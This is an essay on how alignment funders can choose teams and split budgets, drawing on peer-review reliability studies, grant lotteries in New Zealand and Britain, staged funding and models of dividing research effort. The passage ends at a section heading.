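The funders of the Human Genome Project could compare centres on a clear measure before making large awards. Alignment funders usually lack one, and their choices matter most when they concentrate their money. A few large grants can work well even if returns fall as grants grow, provided the funder can recognise the best teams. Otherwise the large grants will probably go to ordinary teams and still bring diminishing returns.

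In the literature Aagaard and colleagues reviewed, supporters of concentrating funding say that it rewards the most capable scientists, and critics reply that reviewers can't identify the most promising projects. Researchers have tested reviewers' judgment by checking whether reviewers agree with one another and whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research.

### Agreement among reviewers

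If two experts give the same proposal unrelated scores, a funder learns little from either. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Reliability is 1 if reviewers always agree, and 0 if two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for different proposals. The estimate was 0, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.14. The paper concluded that a review's result depended more on the reviewer than on the research.

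*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that discussion brought scores within a panel closer together but moved the scores of separate panels further apart. A funder therefore can't assume that another committee would have reached the same consensus as its own.

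However, all 25 applications had already won NIH grants. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this pushes the estimate towards zero. Reliability follows a simple formula:

reliability = V / (V + N/k)

V is the variance between proposals, N is the variance between reviewers of the same proposal, and k is the number of reviewers whose scores the funder averages. The reliability of the average score is V / (V + N/k). In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, so we can set V at 34 and N at 66. Averaging three reviewers raises reliability to 34 / (34 + 22), or 0.61. Suppose we keep only the strong proposals, so that V falls to 5 while reviewers disagree as much as before. The reliability of one reviewer drops to 0.07 because the remaining proposals are too similar for the same reviewers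 to tell apart.

A reliability of 0.61 still leaves a lot to chance, and some funders do worse. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. A typical application received about four reviews, and their average had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. That would be hard in alignment, which has few grantmakers, though researchers can also review proposals.

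Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues suspect that experts notice more debatable problems, or that they are assigned the most complicated applications. Either could happen in alignment, where specialists disagree about which broad approaches make sense. Better-informed reviewers might improve the decisions, but they probably won't produce agreement.

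### Scores and later results

It is more useful to know whether reviewers' scores predict results than whether reviewers agree, because they could all agree and be wrong. Li and Agha (2015) followed 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 (their paper appears in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). The NIH ranks each application on a scale from 0 (best) to 100. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee judged in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution.

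A grant with a score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) earned 15% fewer citations and produced 7% fewer papers, including 22% fewer in the most-cited 0.1%. Before the adjustment for applicants' records, the citation gap was 20%, so about three-quarters of it remained. Reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

They were best at recognising outstanding work. A grant scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than a grant scored near 10, a difference equal to the average number of such papers per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

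*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. It analyzed only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% received no citations.

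These results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each extra point on the scale went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant scored at 15 received on average 96 fewer than one scored at 5. This gap is large, since the average grant in the full data received 291. But grants with the same score typically differed by about 600 citations, so a prediction for any single grant is very unreliable. A funder would therefore gain a good deal by following the scores across a thousand grants, but very little on just one. Some of the gap may also be spurious. Citations have become more common over time and recent winners have needed better scores, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award.

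With the exponent of 0.84 that Fortin and Currie estimated for papers in chemistry, ten small grants beat one large grant if the ten teams are on average at least 69% as productive as the best candidate. Li and Agha's figures imply that a grant one standard deviation worse than another gets about 85% as many citations on average, and a grant two standard deviations worse about 73%. Both are above 69%, so a funder with the NIH's foresight should still split its money. With an exponent of 0.95, the ten teams would have to be 89% as productive, and one large grant would win if they were a full standard deviation worse. The choice for alignment depends on how quickly returns fall and how well funders can tell teams apart, and nobody has measured either.

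### The missing rejected proposals

Both analyses cover only proposals that won money. Li and Agha left out the losers because a grant helps its winner do more research, so comparing winners with losers would mix up the reviewers' skill with the effect of the money. But much of the reviewers' skill may lie in rejecting hopeless applications, which these data leave out. Fang and colleagues narrowed the range further by dropping the worst-scored winners. Their 1% therefore understates how well reviewers can sort all applications, though it may be a fair estimate of how well they can choose between the good ones.

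Leaving out rejected proposals can hide reviewers' mistakes as well as their skill, because brilliant ideas they disliked go unrecorded too. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by following both the successful and unsuccessful teams behind 1,263 proposals that had reached the second round of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, where 41% won grants. The study found no link between the second-round panel's rankings and a project's later success, according to Scoop's *Evaluation of Marsden Fund shows Scientific Output Increased*. Jaffe suggested that the fund could spend much less on that round without making worse decisions.

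Overall, the evidence suggests that reviewers can cut a long list to a short one and sometimes spot an exceptional proposal, but rank the rest of the short list badly. The Alignment Project therefore has more reason to trust its shortlist than its final choice of winners, especially since staff had helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans, which probably made the proposals more alike. Alignment reviewers also have much less evidence to work from than NIH reviewers, who judge fields with long records of success and failure. A regrantor who already knows the applicant well may be an exception.

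### The case for a partial lottery

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, want funders to use reviewers only for what they do well, which is rejecting weak applications, and to have a computer choose among the rest at random. If there were money for 10% of applications, the top 20% to 30% might enter the draw, giving each a chance of between one in three and one in two. Applicants who lost could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their applications, and nobody could have more than one application in a draw. Pier and her co-authors also recommend this kind of lottery, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

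Fang and Casadevall favour lotteries mainly because they think they are fairer. When a funder can support only one application in ten, one hostile review is often enough to sink a good proposal, so a reviewer's dislike of a person, an institution or a line of research matters a great deal. Reviewers also tend to favour safe projects when money is tight. A draw removes these biases from the final choice and may make rejection easier to accept. It would also save money. The NIH's review centre was spending $110 million a year on about 75,000 applications, or roughly $1,500 each, not counting the time applicants spent writing them.

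They also compare a lottery to an index fund, which buys the whole stock market and does better than most professional investors. This comparison is weaker than it looks because share prices already reflect what other investors think of each company. Someone who picks shares at random therefore pays less for bad companies, but a research funder that picks projects at random gets no such discount on bad ones.

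Letting losers re-enter also lowers the chance of winning in later draws. Suppose 100 new applications arrive each round, 30 pass and there is money for 10. In the first draw, each has a 33% chance. If all the losers stay in, the second draw has 50 entrants, each with a 20% chance, and the third has 70, each with a 14% chance. A lottery can share out rejections more fairly, but it can't reduce their number unless researchers give up or submit fewer new proposals.

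The philosopher of science Shahar Avin supports lotteries for a different reason. Reviewers judge a proposal by what has worked before, but the value of a project changes as other researchers finish work around it. A discovery can make similar projects redundant and open up others that used to look pointless. In Avin's computer simulations, funding with a random element did better than peer review when there were many possible projects to explore. Alignment fits that condition fairly well, because researchers have spent long on few of the possible approaches. However, the result depends on how the simulation represents peer review, and real reviewers can deliberately choose something unfamiliar.

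### How New Zealand draws lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has run the longest-standing lottery of this kind since 2013, for its Explorer Grants. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 over up to two years and supports early work on ideas that might transform a field. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Applicants write up to six pages, and the reviewers do not see their names. Three reviewers each answer yes or no on whether the idea could be transformative and whether the plan is viable. A proposal with at least two yes votes enters the draw. Staff then use Excel to give each of these proposals a random number, and fund them in ascending order until the money runs out.

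Most rejections in this lottery come from the reviewers rather than from chance. Between 2013 and 2019 the reviewers rejected 308 of 394 applications. Of the 86 that entered the draw, 56 won and 30 lost. In 2016 and 2018 the draw turned away none, because there was enough money for every proposal that had passed review.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% would accept one for other grants. Among applicants from the earlier rounds, 78% of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to answer the survey. Ten respondents independently suggested funding the outstanding proposals directly and using a lottery only for the rest.

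Because chance decides who wins, a lottery also lets researchers measure what a grant achieves. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 winners and losers of the New Zealand draw over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers, but the uncertainty ranged from 33% fewer to 39% more. The 7% gain that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants lies well inside that range, so the experiment can't distinguish an effect of that size from no effect. The HERC, an Oxford research centre whose staff took part, calls the study a proof of concept and hopes to learn more from a larger British lottery.

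### Lotteries in Europe

Other funders use lotteries more sparingly. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't separate proposals close to the funding line. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany had a jury choose its favourites for a programme of risky research, then drew additional winners from the other proposals the jury considered good enough. Both arrangements still let reviewers pick out exceptional work, the task for which Li and Agha found reviewers most useful.

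The larger British scheme is run by the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which has drawn lots for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Swain, in *The British Academy is trialling a new fairer method of selecting its small research grants*, calls these grants a fitting place to start because they are meant for innovative ideas and pilot studies. Academy fellows check that applications meet a standard, and about 60% do. In 2024–25 the academy made 231 awards from 1,116 applications, so an applicant who passed had about a one-in-three chance.

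Before the lottery, the British Academy received about 600 applications a round. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports an overall rise of about 70%. One aim of the lottery was to reduce assessors' work, but with 1,116 applications instead of about 600, it does so only if the new check takes less than about 54% as long per application as the old assessment.

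Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the academy introduced the lottery and 19% after. Their share of awards also rose by six percentage points, from 11% to 17%, so most of the change in who won seems to come from the change in who applied. That is still an achievement if good researchers had previously not applied because they expected biased reviewers. But the academy had no parallel scheme without a lottery, so the rise may have had other causes. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

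The Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder, has published a more thorough evaluation. In 2023 it began to fund its top-rated proposals directly and choose among the next tier by lottery. NERC (2025) compared four rounds under the new scheme with four earlier ones. White applicants' success rate had been about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants, and the gap fell to about 9. The change was not statistically significant, and nearly half of it came from luck in the draws, since an average draw would have left a gap of about 12. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals would have narrowed the gap very little, because reviewers still decide what is fundable.

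Applications to NERC did not surge as they did at the British Academy, perhaps because NERC limits how many each university can submit. Neither evaluation establishes whether projects chosen by lot produce better or worse research than those reviewers rank highest. CoARA, a coalition of organisations that want to reform research assessment, says in *Assessment lotteries* that the effects of lotteries remain largely unknown. This is partly because the number of applicants needed depends on the outcome a funder wants to measure, and many schemes are too small (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023).

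### The cost of applying

Funders rarely count the time applicants spend on proposals that fail. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) treat a grant competition as a contest in which each applicant's extra effort mainly takes the prize away from somebody else. Suppose ten equally good researchers compete for a grant worth 100 days of research time. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so each has reason to spend up to ten days on the application. If they all spend ten days, they use up 100 days of research time, and science gains nothing overall. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the researchers' ideas differ in quality, so the competition does some good, but they still found that the wasted effort can be comparable to the value of the research, especially when few applicants win.

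The New Zealand survey gives little support to the idea that a partial lottery reduces this waste. Three-quarters of applicants said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent, and only 16% spent less time. In theory, someone who is confident of passing gains nothing by polishing the proposal further, but applicants still had to persuade the reviewers to let them into the draw. Liu and colleagues also cite an Australian study in which shorter application forms saved applicants no time, perhaps because most of the work is deciding what to say.

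New Zealand applicants spent a median of ten days on their proposals, or about 70 days of writing for each grant awarded. At the same rate, the Alignment Project's 800 applications would have taken 8,000 working days, or about 36 years of one person's work, to distribute 60 grants. Some of that time was useful, because writing a research plan often improves the research. But a funder could avoid much of the rest by asking for one page first and inviting full proposals only from applicants with a good chance. Gross and Bergstrom suggest funding researchers for what they have already done, though that would suit established teams better than the many new ones in alignment.

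### Objections to lotteries

Donors may object that nobody is accountable for a random choice. A grantmaker who selected a project that failed can explain why it looked promising and learn from the mistake, which isn't possible when the project was drawn at random. Supporters can reply that reviewers remain answerable for what they let into the draw, and that a funder which ranks near-identical proposals is already relying on chance without admitting it. New Zealand tells each applicant whether reviewers rejected the proposal or it only lost the draw, which is more than many funders disclose. The British Academy's chief executive says that unsuccessful applicants accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The loss of learning is a more serious problem for alignment, where grantmakers are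 few and need practice, although they would still get some by deciding which proposals to admit.

A lottery could also attract people who hope to get lucky with weak proposals. New Zealand received 116 applications in its first year and rejected 99 of them, but it received only 24 the next year. At the British Academy, the number of applications has grown while the share that pass review has stayed at around 60%. But neither scheme offers much money. A $10 million prize open to anyone who passed review would attract more opportunists and require stricter reviewers.

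Lotteries need enough good applicants to draw from. A funder looking for someone to build a secure facility for studying frontier models might find two credible candidates, and it would learn more by talking to both for a week than by choosing at random. Coefficient had only one candidate like Resolution to consider. Lotteries are better suited to grants in the Alignment Project's size range, where many applicants want similar sums for work of uncertain value.

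Lotteries are also risky where a project could do harm. Some alignment research could help developers build more capable models, or teach people how to make a model hide its aims. A New Zealand proposal needs only two yes votes out of three to enter the draw, which is sensible when the worst outcome is a wasted grant. But if a project is dangerous, the reviewer who votes no may be the only one who has noticed. An alignment lottery would need a separate safety check in which one well-argued objection was enough to keep a proposal out of the draw.

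### Staged funding

A funder that can't tell in advance which teams are good can pay to find out. Suppose it gives 100 teams $100,000 each, then gives ten of them $1 million each, then gives one of those ten $10 million. Each stage costs $10 million, so the plan costs $30 million.

Suppose also that ten of the 100 teams are strong and nobody knows which. In the first stage, six of the strong teams and nine of the 90 ordinary ones get promising results. The funder can't tell these 15 apart, so it picks ten at random and gets, on average, four strong teams and six ordinary ones. With $1 million, a strong team has an 80% chance of a clear success and an ordinary team has a 10% chance. If the funder gives the $10 million to one of the teams that succeed, it will choose a strong team about 85% of the time.

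| Stage | Teams | Grant for each team | Average share of teams that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $0.1 million | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | $1 million | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | $10 million | 85% |

The funder could instead have spent the $30 million at the start on three grants of $10 million. To back as many strong teams at that level as it would in stages, its reviewers would have to pick a strong team about 28% of the time, almost three times as often as chance. If reviewers can do better than that, the early stages look expensive. But the first $20 million also pays for research, including the work of ten strong teams in the first stage and four in the second.

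Two-stage funding depends on whether small first grants help the funder identify strong teams. A first grant of $100,000 would pay for one researcher for less than a year at many organisations. That may be enough to test an idea about interpretability on a small model, but it is probably not enough to produce a new proof about debate, and it is no use to a team that must first spend $3 million on compute. If the funder learns nothing from the first stage, there is a one-in-three chance that none of the ten finalists is strong, and the final choice is right only about 40% of the time. The funder would also tend to select teams whose work gives quick results, whether or not that work is the most important. To address these problems, the funder could make fewer, larger first grants in areas with high fixed costs, or judge theorists on whether they have found out that an idea fails.

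Staging also takes time. If each of the first two stages lasts a year, the $10 million arrives two years late, which is a long delay for a funder that expects transformative AI within three or four years. The funder can shorten the wait by giving a team its next grant as soon as the results justify it, without waiting for the other 99 teams. The funder should also make the later money depend on research results, unlike the conditional part of Resolution's grant.

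### How early luck compounds

In the example, six of the ten strong teams never receive $1 million. Four had disappointing first results, and two lost a random choice between teams that looked the same. If later funders treat the missing grant as a sign of weakness, a strong team can shut down because of one piece of bad luck.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) measured this effect among young scientists in the Netherlands. They compared applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant with applicants who narrowly missed one despite almost identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the winners obtained more than twice as much research money as the losers. The researchers found no sign that this was because the winners had achieved more with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards.

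A much larger study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found the same pattern in more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, early winners did better later mainly because they kept applying, not because reviewers favoured them. This is fairly good news, since funders can encourage people to reapply more easily than they can stop reviewers from favouring past winners. Vincent Traag, who led the study, suggests telling applicants how close they came and offering short-term support to those who narrowly missed.

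Staged funding could make this compounding worse, because it gives more to teams that have already won. A funder can limit the damage by letting teams that dropped out apply directly for the second stage, and by judging what each team achieved relative to what it spent. A team that did good work on $50,000 of its own savings might then beat one that did slightly better work with $500,000. A lottery also helps, as long as people remember that the winners were lucky. If a winner lists the grant on a CV as an ordinary prize, they will gain the same unearned advantage.

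### What alignment funders have tried

No alignment funder appears to have awarded research grants by lottery. Funders have tried public applications, regranting and rounds in which donors choose whose rankings to follow, but people still make the final choice in all of these.

There is also little public evidence on how well funders choose teams. In 2022 Open Philanthropy published a check on several hundred forecasts its staff had made about grants across all its causes. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But they were only modestly more accurate than a guess of 50% on every question. They were also about grants Open Philanthropy was making, so they can't be used to tell whether rejected applicants would have done better. No alignment funder seems to have published a comparison of its original rankings with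 what both funded and rejected teams went on to do.

The Alignment Project could start on this at little cost. In two or three years it could ask outside researchers who had not seen the original assessments to judge what all 101 shortlisted teams had achieved. As usual, the comparison would be biased because the money itself helps the winners. A lottery among the proposals near the funding line would remove that bias, but a single round would be about as small as New Zealand's experiment, which could not distinguish a 33% loss from a 39% gain. Several alignment funders would have to run lotteries and pool their results to detect an effect of realistic size.

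## How many separate approaches a budget should support

A funder that can't tell which team is best can still decide how many approaches its teams pursue. If every researcher picks the most promising approach, nobody tries the others, and the field has nothing to fall back on if that one fails. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) models when researchers should divide among approaches, and in what proportions.

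### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. For each method, the chance of success depends on how many chemists use it:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of chemists using the method, p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, k measures how quickly extra chemists help, and e is about 2.718. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

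Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 50% for crystallography and 25% for model-building. The first chemist to use crystallography adds 4.8 percentage points to the group's chance of success, and each one after that adds less. The eighth would add 2.36 points, while the first model-builder would add 2.38, so the eighth chemist should build models. If we place the rest by the same rule, 13 use crystallography and 7 build models, so about a third of the chemists work on the approach that is half as promising. The group's chance is then 49%, compared with 43% if all 20 use crystallography.

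A group of seven or fewer should all use crystallography. By the same reasoning, a funder with little money should back the approach it thinks best and add others as its budget grows. The recent growth in alignment funding is therefore a reason to support more approaches.

The answer can change if a method needs many people before it makes much progress. Kitcher also considers this case, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If each method needs 10 chemists to reach its full potential, the group can staff both, which raises its chance of success from 50% to 75%. If each needs 20, an even split gives a 37.5% chance, and the group should put everyone on crystallography. Alignment approaches with high fixed costs resemble this last example, so a funder with $20 million should not divide it between two approaches that each need $20 million.

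Kitcher then asks whether researchers would divide themselves sensibly without anyone directing them. If chemists all choose the better method, they all use crystallography. The group does better if they want to win a prize, because each person's chance of winning falls as a method gets crowded, so some switch to the other method. In the 20-chemist example, 18 prize-seekers would use crystallography and 2 would build models, for a 46% chance of success. This division achieves about half of the possible improvement over everyone using crystallography.

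Researchers competing for a prize can still fail to take up a method that needs a critical mass of people, because one person who switches to it achieves almost nothing alone. Kitcher's solution is a lab director who can move a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by making one grant large enough to staff a neglected approach. Ten grants that each pay for half a researcher might leave the approach as neglected as before.

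Science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this custom spreads researchers efficiently among programmes when later successes add little to the first. That condition may not hold in alignment, because a second method for detecting deception could catch models that fool the first. Alignment nonprofits also depend more on grants than on credit for discoveries. If their main funder favours one approach, they have a reason to crowd into it.

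No funder knows p or k for any approach to alignment, so no one can use the model to divide a real budget. It does show that it can be right to fund an approach everyone considers worse, and that the case for doing so gets stronger as additional money for the favourite achieves less.

### When researchers share results quickly

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 and 2010 that a scientific community can abandon a good idea too soon because its members share their results too well. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model and tests how far the result holds.

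In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they currently prefer, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If all the doctors talk to one another, they may all drop the new drug after a run of bad luck with it. They then collect no more data on it, so they never discover the mistake. If each doctor talks to only two others, the bad results spread slowly and somebody will probably keep testing the new drug.

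Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, which in the model means few researchers, little data in each round and two options that are nearly equal. With ten doctors, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, a community that shared everything found the better drug 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. When each doctor talked to two others, the community always found it but took 1,977 rounds. A field that expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait 99 times as long to gain less than one percentage point.

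Alignment may well be a hard problem in this sense, because the field is small and its evidence is often ambiguous. But the model is so simple that Rosenstock and colleagues doubt anyone can say which real communities it fits. They also point out better remedies than withholding data. Some researchers can keep investigating an idea that looks less promising, and the community can demand more evidence before giving an idea up. A funder could apply both by paying a team to pursue an unfashionable approach for three years, while the team reads and publishes as freely as everyone else. On this view, the frequent conversations planned at Resolution would be dangerous only if they led several research directors to drop the same idea in the same month.

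More generally, in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle on an answer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work for this reason. The disagreement has to end eventually, though, so a funder that protects unpopular approaches must also be willing to stop funding those that have failed.

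Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method could not detect the relevant kind. Researchers concentrated on stomach acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Zollman thought Palmer's study had been too influential. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked this in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid, so researchers had mostly given up on bacteria before Palmer published his study.

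Radomski and colleagues describe several likely reasons. Other scientists had failed to replicate early findings about bacteria, doctors had become interested in stress, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The operation is the most interesting reason for alignment funders, because a field can neglect the right approach when a rival produces useful results sooner, regardless of how much its researchers talk to one another.

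### Ten small teams or one large one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a budget can pay for either one large team with a 20% chance of solving an alignment problem or ten small teams with a 3% chance each. If the small teams' chances are independent, there is a 74% chance (0.97^10) that all ten fail and a 26% chance that at least one succeeds, so the small teams look like the better choice.

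That advantage is fragile even if the teams are independent, because it depends on a difference too small for any grantmaker to detect. If each small team had a 2.2% chance instead of 3%, the ten together would have a 20% chance, the same as the large team.

Now suppose that all ten teams are developing ways to catch dangerous plans by reading the reasoning that a model writes down, and that these methods can work only if the written reasoning reflects how the model really decides. If this assumption has a 50% chance of being true, a team with a 3% chance overall must have a 6% chance when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false. If the assumption has only a 20% chance of being true, the same team must have a 15% chance when it is true. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then:

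- assumption 50% likely: 0.5 × (1 − 0.94^10) = 23%
- assumption 20% likely: 0.2 × (1 − 0.85^10) = 16%

Each team is as good as before, but the teams now tend to fail together. They do worse than the large team whenever the shared assumption is less than about 32% likely to be true.

The first few additional approaches avoid most of this loss, so a funder doesn't need ten unrelated ones. If five of the teams relied on one assumption that was 20% likely to be true and the other five on an unrelated one that was equally likely, their combined chance of success would rise from 16% to 21%. With five unrelated assumptions and two teams relying on each, it would be 25%, close to the 26% for ten unrelated approaches. One large organisation could also pursue five approaches if its managers were willing to keep all five going.

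### Whether one success is enough

The probability example counts a single success as a solution. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways separate efforts can combine. Sometimes only the best effort matters, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. Sometimes the efforts add up, like donations to a fund. Sometimes the weakest effort decides the result, as when each landowner on an island maintains a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

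Suppose a funder supports two independent projects, one with an 80% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. A new grant would add 10 percentage points to whichever project receives it. The table shows what the funder would gain under each of Hirshleifer's cases.

| What matters | Before the grant | Grant to the stronger project | Grant to the weaker project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best: chance that at least one succeeds | 82% | 91% | 84% |
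| Sum: expected number of successes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weakest: chance that both succeed | 8% | 9% | 16% |

The funder should give the money to the stronger project if one success is enough, and to the weaker one if both must succeed. Two funders who agree on every probability could therefore make opposite grants because they disagree about whether alignment needs both projects to succeed.

In their launch post, Resolution's founders describe a set of research bets "all of which could fail", any one of which would increase confidence in advanced AI if it succeeded. The outcome therefore depends on the best effort. But they say debate needs both a theorist's proof and training that reaches the equilibrium, so its success depends on the weaker of the two.

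The ten small teams are much less likely to succeed if alignment has two essential parts and five independent teams work on each. The chance that at least one of the five solves their part is 14%, so the chance that both parts get solved is only 2%. The large team's chance would fall too if its 20% applied to a single part, so this doesn't show that the large team is better. It does mean that a funder should worry about parts of the problem that nobody is working on. Small teams that choose their own topics may leave such gaps. A director at a large organisation could fill them by reassigning staff, and a funder could fill them by inviting proposals on the missing part.

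Safety checks fall between the best and weakest cases for funding several approaches. Suppose a developer runs three tests on a model, and each catches 70% of dangerous behaviours. If the tests' misses are independent, only 2.7% get past all three. If they all miss the same 30%, the second and third tests add nothing. Several imperfect methods can be very valuable together, but only if they fail in different ways.

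Some parts of alignment seem essential, such as deciding what behaviour to aim for and finding out whether a model behaves that way, but one good method might be enough for each. If so, a funder should first make sure that each essential part has a capable team working on it, and then pay for a few different attempts at each. This is difficult because researchers don't agree on which parts are essential.

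### Whether alignment teams really differ

Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that most of these bets are purely empirical, with researchers experimenting on models without much theory to explain the results. They think this happened because urgent problems that need solving before superintelligence arrives have drawn researchers in. The founders do not count the bets, and they are raising money for an alternative, but their explanation is plausible. The bacterial theory of ulcers lost support in a similar way, while treatments aimed at acid were helping patients.

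The spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used alignment technique, fits their explanation. The technique trains a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. Resolution's Geoffrey Irving had an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. It then became standard across the industry, partly because it makes chatbots more useful to customers as well as better behaved. An approach without a commercial use would have had to spread on its scientific merits alone.

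Chris Olah and a few colleagues at OpenAI did much of the early work on tracing the circuits inside neural networks, a form of interpretability research. Several of them continued it at Anthropic, which they helped found in 2021. Google DeepMind, university groups and some small nonprofits and start-ups now work on interpretability too. This growth is a success for interpretability, but a funder that supports five of these small groups is supporting fewer than five separate approaches.

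Approaches also disappear when the organisation behind them changes its plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, was for years the main organisation working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. In 2024 it shifted its focus to policy and communication. That year OpenAI, a far larger organisation, dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Because both large and small organisations can abandon a line of research, an approach is safer if two organisations with different funders are pursuing it.

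Small alignment teams often share a main funder, a training programme (MATS) and grant reviewers. Founders who learned from the same mentors and write proposals for the same reviewers may well make the same assumptions. Small teams in other sciences tend to draw on older and less popular work, but they usually have a much wider choice of funders and teachers.

Shared training or a shared selection process does not always lead to similar research. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus trained at MATS but chose singular learning theory, which very few people in alignment were studying. The Alignment Project funded economists, optimiser researchers and LawZero through a single selection process. Much of this variety came from mathematics, physics and economics, so a funder that wants new approaches might do better to recruit people from other fields than to support more teams who trained together.

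Nobody seems to have measured how much the assumptions of alignment teams overlap. A funder could begin by asking every applicant which assumption, if false, would make their work useless, and comparing the answers. Some overlap would do little harm. If all ten small teams in the probability example relied on an assumption that was 80% likely to be true, their combined chance would fall only from 26% to 25%. One such assumption might be that future AI systems will be neural networks much like today's. The assumptions to look for are those that many teams share but informed people outside those teams think are probably wrong.

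## Which alignment problems need large teams

How many approaches a budget can support depends on what each one costs to start. The formula a × F^b leaves out a team's fixed cost, c, for such things as compute, security and engineering. Only the rest of a grant F pays for research:

output = a × (F − c)^b

A grant no larger than c produces nothing, and a very large one runs into diminishing returns if the funding exponent, b, is below 1. The grant with the most output per dollar lies in between, at the size where a slightly larger grant would raise output and cost by the same percentage. One more dollar raises output by a fraction b/(F − c) and cost by a fraction 1/F. These are equal when bF = F − c, which gives:

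best grant = c / (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, the best grant is twice the fixed cost, which is $100,000 for a fixed cost of $50,000 and $10 million for a fixed cost of $5 million. Two kinds of research with equally steep diminishing returns can therefore need grants of very different sizes. These figures are invented, and no one has estimated b or c for any kind of alignment research. If b is 1 or more, there is no best size, because output per dollar keeps rising with the grant.

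In the $5 million example, a grant that is too small loses more output per dollar than one that is too large. A $20 million grant, twice the best size, produces 87% as much per dollar as a grant of the best size, while a $5 million grant, half the best size, produces nothing. A funder unsure of the fixed cost should therefore lean towards larger grants. If its whole budget is $20 million, two grants of $10 million would produce about 15% more than a single grant, but three equal grants would produce no more than the single grant. This assumes that the funder has several equally good teams to choose from.

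### Mathematical theory

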